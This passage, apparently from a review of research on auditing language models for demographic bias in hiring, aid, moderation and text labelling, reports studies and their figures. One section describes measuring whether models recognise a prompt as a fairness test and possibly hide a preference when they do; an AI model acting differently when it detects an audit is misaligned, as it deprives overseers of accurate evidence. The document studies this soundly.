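Roy and colleagues' caste test used only single résumés and found no significant overall difference between surname groups. They made 80 versions of each résumé with Indian names, and compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, with other surnames. Some of the large gaps between individual names appeared only after the résumé was weakened. GPT-OSS-120B scored both "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 on the complete IT résumé, but 55 and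 78 respectively after two qualifications were removed. The researchers picked these examples afterwards from many scores, so the examples show instability in individual cases, not a pattern of caste bias.

When the same models invented names for people in these occupations, only 8 to 11 percent of the surnames came from the protected groups, which make up about 29 percent of India's population. So the models showed a strong association in the text they generated but no average difference in their scores.

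Roy and colleagues also tested 400 first names associated with five racial and ethnic groups in the United States. They found 29 significant differences between groups, all in Nemotron-3-Ultra. That model gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper's general finding of "little or no bias" therefore understates the bias in that model. Neither name test asked models to compare candidates in pairs or lists, so the study cannot show whether doing so would have revealed more bias.

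### Charitable aid and a change of direction

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) varied both the task format and the names. Lukk wrote requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on appeals from the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, and used names to signal race and gender. Fourteen models rated 600 requests from 1 to 5, ranked groups of two, four or five requests, and divided $10,000 among the people in each group.

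When the models rated requests separately, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than white claimants. Hispanic claimants were 0.044 positions lower, though that could be chance, and Black claimants showed no clear difference. The same models therefore appeared to favour Asian claimants when rating and penalise them when ranking. The effects are small. A difference of 0.067 positions is equivalent to losing one place in about every 15 rankings.

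Lukk also compared two ways of grouping requests into bundles. In a transparent bundle, the requests are identical except for the names, so the purpose of the test is easy to guess. In a disguised bundle, the stories differ too. Lukk rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often with each story and in each position. No single disguised bundle provides a fair comparison, but the differences between stories cancel out over the whole set.

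The typical model split the money equally in every transparent bundle that varied race, but in only 2 percent of the disguised ones. Disguising the bundles raised the average racial gap from $36 to $121 and the average gender gap from $25 to $102. Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate bias.

Part of the increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction, and such an average is above zero even when the gaps are random. Equal splits remove this noise along with any bias, but different stories bring the noise back. A control group of disguised bundles with no racial differences would show how large a gap noise alone produces.

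The reason for a claimant's need mattered far more than the claimant's name. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as being laid off, received $469 more than those whose own choices had caused it. Claimants who mentioned a stigmatised cause, such as heavy drinking, received $795 more if they also described efforts to change.

### Testing the result in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the change of direction Lukk reported also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two models with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three without (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra). For each field, they combined 12 invented profiles with Lukk's 40 names. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision,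 and ranked applications in groups of four.

Before collecting any data, the researchers chose their main test, which was whether the gap between Black and white job applicants would reverse between rating and ranking. They found no sign that it did. They had also planned 36 comparisons, covering three racial groups and women in three formats and three fields, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In the yes-or-no format, models shortlisted 56 percent of applicants, and the rates for Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points.

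Vohra and Ravikiran added two controls that Lukk's study lacked: a transparent bundle, in which only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, and a disguised bundle, in which all four names came from the same racial group. They also showed each model its earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. This measures test recognition, which is whether a model identifies a prompt as a test of its fairness.

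| Applications in the bundle | Tied | Identified as a fairness test, multiple choice | Identified as a fairness test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, names from four racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality, names from four racial groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, names from one racial group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

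The experiment cannot show whether the models tied applicants in the first row because they recognised a test and hid a racial preference, or because they treat otherwise identical applications equally. They also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby, and they identified both kinds of transparent bundle as fairness tests equally often. Lukk had argued that equal splitting was specific to race and gender, because models rarely split money equally when only the cause of the hardship differed. But the cause of a hardship is relevant to who deserves help, while a hobby is irrelevant to a loan.

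The last two columns show how much measured test recognition depends on how the question is asked. When the listed answers included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", models chose it for 74 percent of the bundles that contained no racial difference. When they answered in their own words, they described only 5 percent of those bundles that way. Listing the answer evidently prompted models to choose it. Answers to the open question suggest that disguising the test works, though a model may sometimes recognize a test without mentioning it.

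A finding of no bias means little if the audit could not have detected any. Researchers check this with planted controls, which are disparities of known size added to the test data. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in the triage rankings. They measured 0.48 standard deviations for a planted disparity of 0.50, and 0.19 for one of 0.25. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, they measured 0.08 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. Lukk's ranking penalty is about 0.06 on this scale, so the audit would have caught a large disparity but not one of the size in dispute.

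**Equivalence bounds.** Researchers use an ordinary significance test to check whether an effect differs from zero, and an equivalence test to check whether the data can rule out an effect above a certain size. They choose that size, called the margin, in advance and check whether the whole 90 percent interval lies within it. The end of the interval furthest from zero is the equivalence bound.

Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's results, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings, as margins. The estimates below compare Black and white applicants.

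| Test | Estimate (95% interval) | Can it rule out an effect of the published size? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 points (+0.002 to +0.092) | Yes, the bound is 0.084 |
| Lending, rating | +0.045 points (+0.016 to +0.074) | Yes |
| Triage, rating | +0.003 points (−0.015 to +0.021) | Yes |
| Hiring, ranking | +0.008 positions (−0.044 to +0.060) | Yes, the bound is 0.052 |
| Lending, ranking | No significant difference | No, it could reliably detect only 0.132 or more |
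| Triage, ranking | No significant difference | No, it could reliably detect only 0.232 or more |

In the hiring ranking experiment, the original 150 bundles gave a bound of 0.174, which was far too wide, so the researchers added 600 more after seeing the first estimate. They disclosed the addition and kept it out of the 36 planned comparisons.

The four conclusive results rule out effects as large as Lukk's, but not smaller ones. Ratings in hiring and lending still favour Black applicants, by about half the amount Lukk found. The ranking test's margin is based on the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants, but the bound applies to Black applicants, for whom Lukk found no ranking penalty. The study found no significant ranking penalty for Asian job applicants, but it did not establish an equally tight bound for them.

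The change of direction may have failed to appear partly because Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, whereas Lukk forced the models to choose. I think this explanation fits Lukk's figures poorly, because the penalty for Asian claimants was larger in disguised bundles (0.075 positions) than in transparent ones (0.050). Models also almost never tried to tie disguised requests, even when Lukk's rules left them no other way to express equality. The content of the aid requests may matter more. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's requests on their five models, both effects were in the original direction, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

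Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions on average. The effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The difference between the two was too uncertain to establish that order matters more than race or gender.

The study also nearly produced a false result when one rewording of the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. The researchers then found that their schedule for this part of the test had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. An audit built around matched applications can lose the match when it uses only a subset of them.

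Most of the models answered without reasoning first. When the researchers turned reasoning on for two models, the ratings advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This was a small exploratory test, but it suggests that results from models answering without reasoning may not apply to systems that reason before deciding.

### Models that favour their own writing

Applicants increasingly use language models to write the résumés that other language models assess. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model favours its own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common and had models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the résumé. An evaluating model then compared two summaries of the same person, presented in random order, and picked the stronger one.

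Xu and colleagues define self-preference as how often a model picks its own summary minus how often it picks the alternative. A self-preference of 82 percent means the model chose its own summary 91 percent of the time and the human one 9 percent. After adjusting for features of the writing such as length, tone and vocabulary, they found a self-preference of 67 to 82 percent in the larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It was 28 percent in Mistral-7B, and the smallest model showed none.

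A model might choose its own summaries because they are better than the human-written ones, and a statistical adjustment for word choice cannot fully account for quality. The researchers therefore asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. Three models still tended to choose their own summary when the human judges preferred the human-written one. This is stronger evidence of an unjustified preference, although each person judged only 30 pairs.

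Much of this apparent "self-preference" may be a preference for machine-written prose in general. The effect was much weaker when the alternative came from another model rather than a person. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 percent over GPT-4o's and 15.5 percent over Llama 3.3's, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. To test this explanation, researchers could have a model choose between a human's summary and one by a different model, which this experiment did not do. The answer matters to applicants because it determines whether they would need to guess which model an employer uses or could benefit from using any of them.

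In a later check, Xu and colleagues asked the models to polish the original summaries instead of writing new ones, which is closer to how many applicants use them. The models' preference for their own versions over human writing was generally weaker but persisted, and for some models it still exceeded 90 percent. Results for comparisons between models remained mixed. DeepSeek-V3's preference for its own work over GPT-4o's rose to about 23 percent.

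The researchers also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each pool, human-written and machine-written versions of five people's applications competed for four places. The machine-written versions were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Real applicants differ in experience and skills, so style would probably matter less in a real pool than among paired applications from the same five people.

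Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text lowered the preference from 79 to 30 percent for Llama 3.3, but only from 72 to 60 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Letting each large model vote alongside two very small ones reduced the preference to between 23 and 30 percent. The small models show less of it, but they may also be worse at recognising a good candidate, so an employer would need to check that the panel still selects well. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

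### Ranking lives and outcomes by forced choice

Researchers have used the same method of repeated comparisons to infer what models value. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or a ceramic mug. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, required the models to answer only "A" or "B", and recorded how often each outcome won.

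They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry. It gives each outcome *x* an average value μₓ, called its utility, and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the utilities differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model picks the better outcome about 84 percent of the time. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0 percent of choices that the researchers had kept out of the fitting. The same procedure applied to random answers predicted 50.3 percent.

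To compare human lives, the researchers varied the number of people and their country, and fitted a curve of the form *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. On this measure, GPT-4o treated roughly ten lives in the United States as equal to one in Japan. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above those in the United States.

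An exchange rate like this can exaggerate a weak preference. If two countries share the same *a*, the rate is exp[(*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*]. With invented values of 0.1 for *a* and 0.23 for the gap in *b*, the rate is about ten to one. But if the variances add up to 1, a model choosing between one life in each country would pick the favoured country only 59 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore report the underlying choices along with the exchange rate.

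The order in which options are presented could create apparent preferences. When two options were close in value, GPT-4o often answered "A" in both orders, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a way of expressing indifference. For example, when offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever was labeled A. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders counts "always A" as an even split, and this made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices.

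Averaging over both orders answers the simplest version of the objection. A model that always picked A would show no preference between countries after averaging, so a fixed position habit cannot explain the exchange rates. It is less certain that the habit "expresses" indifference, because a position bias that determines the answer whenever two options are close would produce the same results without expressing anything.

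Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model ranked people from some countries above people from others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair, so all 11 countries came out equal. The test used average ratings instead of exchange rates, but it shows that the inequality between countries depended on the lack of a neutral answer.

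Other models also choose a neutral option when they have one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depended. On questions about their stated preferences, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent.

Supporters of forced choice reply that post-training teaches models to answer sensitive questions neutrally, and that removing the neutral option reveals associations the models would otherwise not express. Both accounts fit the results. GPT-4o could have a consistent but very weak leaning that decides the answer only when nothing else can. High accuracy in predicting its choices doesn't settle this, because even a weak leaning can produce perfectly consistent choices. It is more useful for auditors to test the format the real system uses, since a tool that must always name a winner could act on a leaning that would never show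 in a tool that allows ties.

Reasoning may also weaken these preferences. In a comment quoted in the online discussion *Frontier LLM Race/Sex Exchange Rates*, Mazeika said that letting models reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, the rate at which lives are valued equally.

Even a stable ranking may not affect what a model does outside the questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used to fit them, but the paper reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. *Do LLMs Have Desires* describes a way to look for such a gap by offering a model an outcome it ranks highly as a reward and checking whether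 its work improves. The test needs tasks on which a model can do better when urged to try harder. Telling models to give their "absolute best effort" did not raise their scores on standard science, mathematics and coding tests, but it did improve persuasive essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, so the experiment used those.

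## Tests of scores and labels against known answers

A screener that advanced applicants by coin toss would pass an audit that tests only for equal treatment. Given enough applicants, it would advance half of every group and show no callback gap, but it would also advance half of the people who could not do the job.

Validity is how well a score or label measures what it is supposed to measure, such as an applicant's fitness for a job. Consistency is how closely answers agree when someone repeats the request, rewords it or sends it to another model. A program that rejects every applicant is perfectly consistent, but its answers contain no information about who is suitable.

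An auditor needs known answers to measure validity. Employers rarely have them for the people they rejected, and vendors publish little evidence of validity. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of 18 companies selling pre-employment assessments, which found that only one had published validation studies.

### Résumé pairs with a known better candidate

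Castleman and colleagues constructed their own known answers from candidates' qualifications. A candidate who has every relevant qualification that another has, plus at least one more, is better, however an employer weighs the qualifications. Two candidates with the same relevant qualifications are equal.

The researchers collected 186 job advertisements and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. A model then wrote a résumé with exactly the required qualifications, a weaker version missing one to three of them, and a stronger version with one to three preferred ones added. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a set, in case models favoured their own writing. Nine models judged 6,809 pairs of résumés in random order and could decline to choose.

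The lower end of each range in the table is for the résumés that Claude wrote, and the upper end is for those that Gemini wrote. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Three qualifications apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
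| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

When the candidates differed by one qualification, Llama 3.3 70B picked the stronger one no more often than would be expected by chance. However, 94 percent of its errors were refusals to choose, and it rarely preferred the weaker candidate. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the weaker candidate in 65 percent of its errors, which is worse for an employer that acts on the answer. A model that always declined to choose would get every equal pair right and every unequal pair wrong, so the results for the two kinds of pair have to be read together.

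Some of the "known" answers are open to dispute. In one pair, seven of eight models did not distinguish between a candidate with a computer science degree and one who listed no education. The advertisement asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so the models may have been right. In another, the stronger résumé differed only by a sentence about the candidate's curiosity and passion for technology. It made no difference to six of nine models, and a recruiter might reasonably ignore it too. Most of the edits changed skills or experience, and the results for those are more convincing. Overall, though, the results are somewhat optimistic, because accuracy fell by an average of 9 points when the researchers started from real résumés posted on Reddit.

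Castleman and colleagues also counted which groups the models picked when they made an unjustified choice between equal candidates. When only the names signalled race and gender, the models picked white men in 10 percent of cases and the other groups in 11 or 12 percent. When the résumés mentioned awards or organisations tied to a group, the figures were 14 percent for white men and 22 to 25 percent for Black men, Black women and white women. When the models had to choose, they selected white men least often, though GPT-5 was close to even. Most of the recent name experiments point in the same direction. The larger gap, with awards and organisations, is harder to interpret because an award from an association for white professionals would look odd on a real résumé, and a model may react to that.

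Rewording the prompt hardly affected GPT-5, which chose the better software engineer 94 percent of the time under all three wordings. For Gemma 3 12B, one rewording cut correct choices from 96 to 69 percent and raised correct refusals from 37 to 89 percent. An employer who rewords a prompt could unintentionally turn a tool that nearly always picks someone into one that often declines to choose.

A model's decisions can also differ between formats, such as scores and yes-or-no answers. Roy and colleagues, who built their résumés in the same way, measured how well each model's best cut-off score reproduced its own yes-or-no answers. Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 98.7 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 78.4 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. Despite this consistency, Nemotron-3-Ultra's yes-or-no answers had rarely changed when qualifications were missing.

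### A vendor's test on real applicants

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models with the Match Score of Eightfold, a company that sells recruitment software. The test used about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, taken from Eightfold's records of real applicants and what employers decided about them. The candidates had declared their race, gender or both. Software removed names and other personal details from the résumés before any models were given them.

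The paper counts a candidate as successful if the employer offered them an on-site interview or a job, or hired them. It measures accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random scoring gives 0.5. To measure disparity, the paper treats a score at or above the model's median as selection. The ratios below divide the selection rate of the least selected group by that of the most selected group, and US guidance treats a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign.

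| Model | AUC | Ratio by gender | Ratio by race | Ratio by race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.881 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
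| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.666 |

A low ratio can occur without a large gap between Black and white candidates. GPT-4o's 0.774 compares its selection rate for Native American candidates, 59.3 percent, with its rate for Asian candidates, 76.6 percent. The model selected 65.9 percent of Black candidates and 68.5 percent of white candidates, a ratio of 0.96.

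Eightfold sells purpose-built models, so it has a commercial interest in the result. All four authors work there, one of them as co-founder and chief technology officer. In the company's branded edition of the paper, Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that a purpose-built model can meet regulators' fairness requirements "out of the box".

The design also favours Match Score. Eightfold trained it on hiring data, while the language models received only a prompt. The known answers are employers' past decisions, so a model scores well by predicting what recruiters do, even if they chose badly. If some of those recruiters saw Match Score's rating before deciding, the rating would have helped produce the outcome it was tested against. The paper does not give each group's success rate, so readers cannot tell how much the language models' disparities reflect differences in the actual outcomes.

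The comparison is still useful evidence that general-purpose models can produce unequal selection rates for real applicants when names are removed. An outside researcher would need the same records to check whether Match Score is better.

### Moderation systems and the same hateful sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including four general-purpose language models, that platforms can use to detect hate speech and decide whether a post stays online. Fasching and Lelkes generated more than 1.3 million sentences. The hateful ones combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, one of 55 insults and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group appeared with every insult, so any difference in a system's average score between two groups comes from the words used to name them.

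The average score for hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The gap between systems depended on whom the sentences targeted.

| Target of the sentences | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| "Woke people" | 0.417 (OpenAI's moderation service) | 0.943 (Mistral's moderation service) |
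| Christians | 0.588 (GPT-4o and Perspective) | 0.970 (Mistral's moderation service) |
| Asians | 0.627 (Perspective) | 0.999 (Mistral's moderation service) |
| Black people, by the most severe slur | 0.810 (Perspective) | 1.0 (Mistral's moderation service and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

Scores from different systems are hard to compare. OpenAI's service seemed to flag anything above 0.40, and Mistral's anything above 0.629, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that both scored at 0.5. Fasching and Lelkes therefore also examined the yes-or-no labels where a system gave them. The general-purpose models applied different cut-offs to different groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged almost any sentence that contained certain slurs, whatever score they gave it.

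Averaged over all seven systems, identical insults scored 0.822 when they targeted a sexual orientation, 0.786 for race, 0.576 for social class and 0.500 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Some of this difference is defensible, because the paper defines hate speech as disparagement based on protected characteristics, which would exclude insults to activists. But the researchers gave the models no definition, because they wanted to see what each system would classify as hate speech without one. The results therefore combine errors with disagreements about what the term covers.

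The systems differed most clearly on sentences that praised a group while using a slur for it. When the slur was against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored it 0.03. A platform could reasonably want either result, but it would need to know which one a system produces before choosing it.

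Newer models agree more when they have a written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asked models to apply the rules of the social network Bluesky. On a set of moderated posts, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 reached 0.78 on a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each model kept 95 to 96 percent of its decisions when the instructions were made more or less detailed. When two models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules, so part of the disagreement was about which rule applied.

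*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared a short definition of hate speech with a long one that spelled out exclusions. The long version reduced disagreement with Claude Opus 4.6 in every comparison, in one case from 12.1 to 1.9 per 1,000 conversations. The small model GPT-5.4 Nano still tended to match keywords and skip the exclusions. For example, it treated discussions of stereotypes as hate speech. When it disagreed with Opus, it was stricter 93 percent of the time. Models could agree on most posts but differ on those about one small group, so high overall agreement doesn't rule out unequal protection.

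### Research conclusions drawn from labelled text

When researchers use labels to test hypotheses, the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated notes for 10,000 patients in a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more bad reactions than an older drug. The true effect was 1.0.

| How the labeller errs | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
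|---|---|---|
| Gets 15 percent of all labels wrong at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25 percent of reactions to the new drug and 1 percent of reactions to the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3 percent of reactions to the new drug and 30 percent of reactions to the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The second labeller is more accurate than the first, but it makes the new drug look much safer than it is because its false negative rate is unequal.

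The problem also occurs with real data. Yang and Wang had eight models grade essays from a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils. The programme's estimated effect on social studies essays was 0.44 with human grades and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' grades. GPT-OSS-120B's grades correlated best with the human grades, but another model's grades produced the closest estimate. In a study of Russian state television, results from some models reproduced the finding that news programmes credit officials for good economic news, while results from others suggested that the programmes blame officials for bad news.

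Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, estimated how common such failures are. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. Their measure of risk is

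risk = ½ × (false positives + missed effects + reversed effects),

where false positives are a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels show no significant difference, and the other two are shares of those for which they do. The risk was about 31 percent for the strongest models and 50 percent for the smallest. Missed effects were the most common error.

A dishonest researcher could do much worse by choosing selectively among the same models and prompts. Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result this way for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, and could reverse the direction of 68.3 percent of the real differences.

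The method counts a result as wrong if it crosses the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so a trivial change near the threshold counts as much as a serious one. Error rates approached 70 percent for results close to the threshold. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, but the remedy of using only human labels does not depend on the model's age. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. However, small samples miss more real effects.

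The task explained 21 percent of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could account for, and prompt wording explained less than 1 percent. Wording can still change a result, even if no particular style of prompt reliably makes it safer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that restructuring a prompt's clauses shifted results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings of the same meaning, though swapping in synonyms made no significant difference.

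*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* proposes reporting how often pairs of equivalent prompts give the same label. If a model labels a text "hostile" under only four of five prompts, six of the ten pairs agree, or 60 percent. A majority vote would return "hostile" and hide the disagreement.

### When the human labels are in doubt

Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so they could treat the remaining labels as correct. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) kept the difficult texts. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave 13 models, 165 crowd workers and three doctoral students the same codebooks.

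All but one older, weaker model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The models also tended to disagree with each other on the same texts as the students did, and a clearer codebook increased agreement both among people and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the human label should not automatically be treated as correct when a person and a model disagree.

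The three students were the researchers themselves, and they drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, which could have made the instructions easier for models to follow. They repeated the analysis with the original, more detailed codebooks from three papers and reached the same main findings. The result is persuasive about individual labels, but the danger in the antibiotic example remains, because a model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make its mistakes mostly in one group. Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well human labellers agreed on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion.

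Testing a program against human decisions can't reveal a prejudice that the humans shared. The program at St George's reproduced its selectors' choices, so it would have scored highly in a test against them. A fairer program would have lost marks for every woman it chose whom the selectors had unfairly rejected. Eightfold's test has the same weakness wherever employers' decisions were unfair. More labels of the same kind would not help. An auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from the old decisions, such as job performance or constructed pairs like those of Castleman and colleagues.

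There may be no such outside evidence for hate speech, because the label depends partly on how people receive the words. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. It reviews research in which labellers' identity and experience affected what they called hateful, and amateurs applied the label more often than experts. Members of the same community also differ, so a platform cannot settle the matter by asking one representative. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) links gaps in who does the labelling to unequal protection from comments that people find toxic. Somebody has to decide whose view the label should represent, and an agency that asks a model to flag "DEI" without defining it leaves that decision to the model.

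Researchers can report how much a result depends on the doubtful cases. Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between models to choose texts for human review, then calculate a range of results that allows for the remaining ambiguity. In a simplified example, if 300 of 1,000 posts are clearly hostile and the models disagree about another 100, the hostile share is between 30 and 40 percent. The range is too narrow if all the models make the same mistake, because the posts they mislabel are not counted as doubtful.

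## Evidence from inside the model and from its stated reasons

The experiments described so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. They can show that a name or a dialect changes a decision, but not how it does so, or whether equal results would remain equal under a different prompt. To investigate these questions, researchers examine the numbers a model computes before it responds and the reasons it gives.

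*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box access" to mean that an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed in training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes from a particular input. Outside-the-box access covers records such as training data, documentation and the developer's test results.

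*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because outputs are direct evidence of how a particular system behaves. But nobody can test every prompt. If two groups get equal results, the model may not be using race, or it may represent race in a way that would affect decisions in another setting. An auditor with white-box access can look for that representation and alter it.

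### How to neutralise race or gender inside a model

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across these numbers.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used this property to reduce bias in hiring decisions. For race, the method works as follows at each layer.

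1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios, some about Black people and some about white people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each entry by its standard deviation, so that entries which always vary widely don't dominate, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Calculate how far each group's average lies along *u*. The halfway point is the neutral value *b*.
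4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation *v* to the neutral value along *u*:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*.

Suppose that activations had only two entries, equally variable, with averages of (5, 1) for one group and (3, 1) for the other. The direction would be (1, 0) and the neutral value would be 4. The edit would change an applicant's activation from (4.6, 2) to (4, 2), leaving the second entry, which might represent experience, unchanged. In a real model, the direction may overlap with other information, so the edit can also affect unrelated abilities.

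A simpler edit sets the position along *u* to zero. In preliminary tests, this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In the toy example, zero is far outside the model's normal range of 3 to 5, which may explain the failure.

Neither edit removes all information about race from the model. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that after a linear edit like these, a more flexible program can readily recover the attribute from the activations. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found that attributes remained partly recoverable even after more elaborate methods. An edit can still succeed if the remaining information no longer changes the model's decisions.

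### Anti-bias instructions that stopped working

Karvonen and Marks first tested whether an employer could prevent bias by telling a model to be fair. They changed the names and pronouns on 111 résumés from information technology workers and wrote four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a long statement about equal opportunity. With a simple prompt, the instructions worked, and the racial gap in interview rates was no more than about 2 percentage points in the four open models.

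The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Most of the prompts still lacked a detailed job description.

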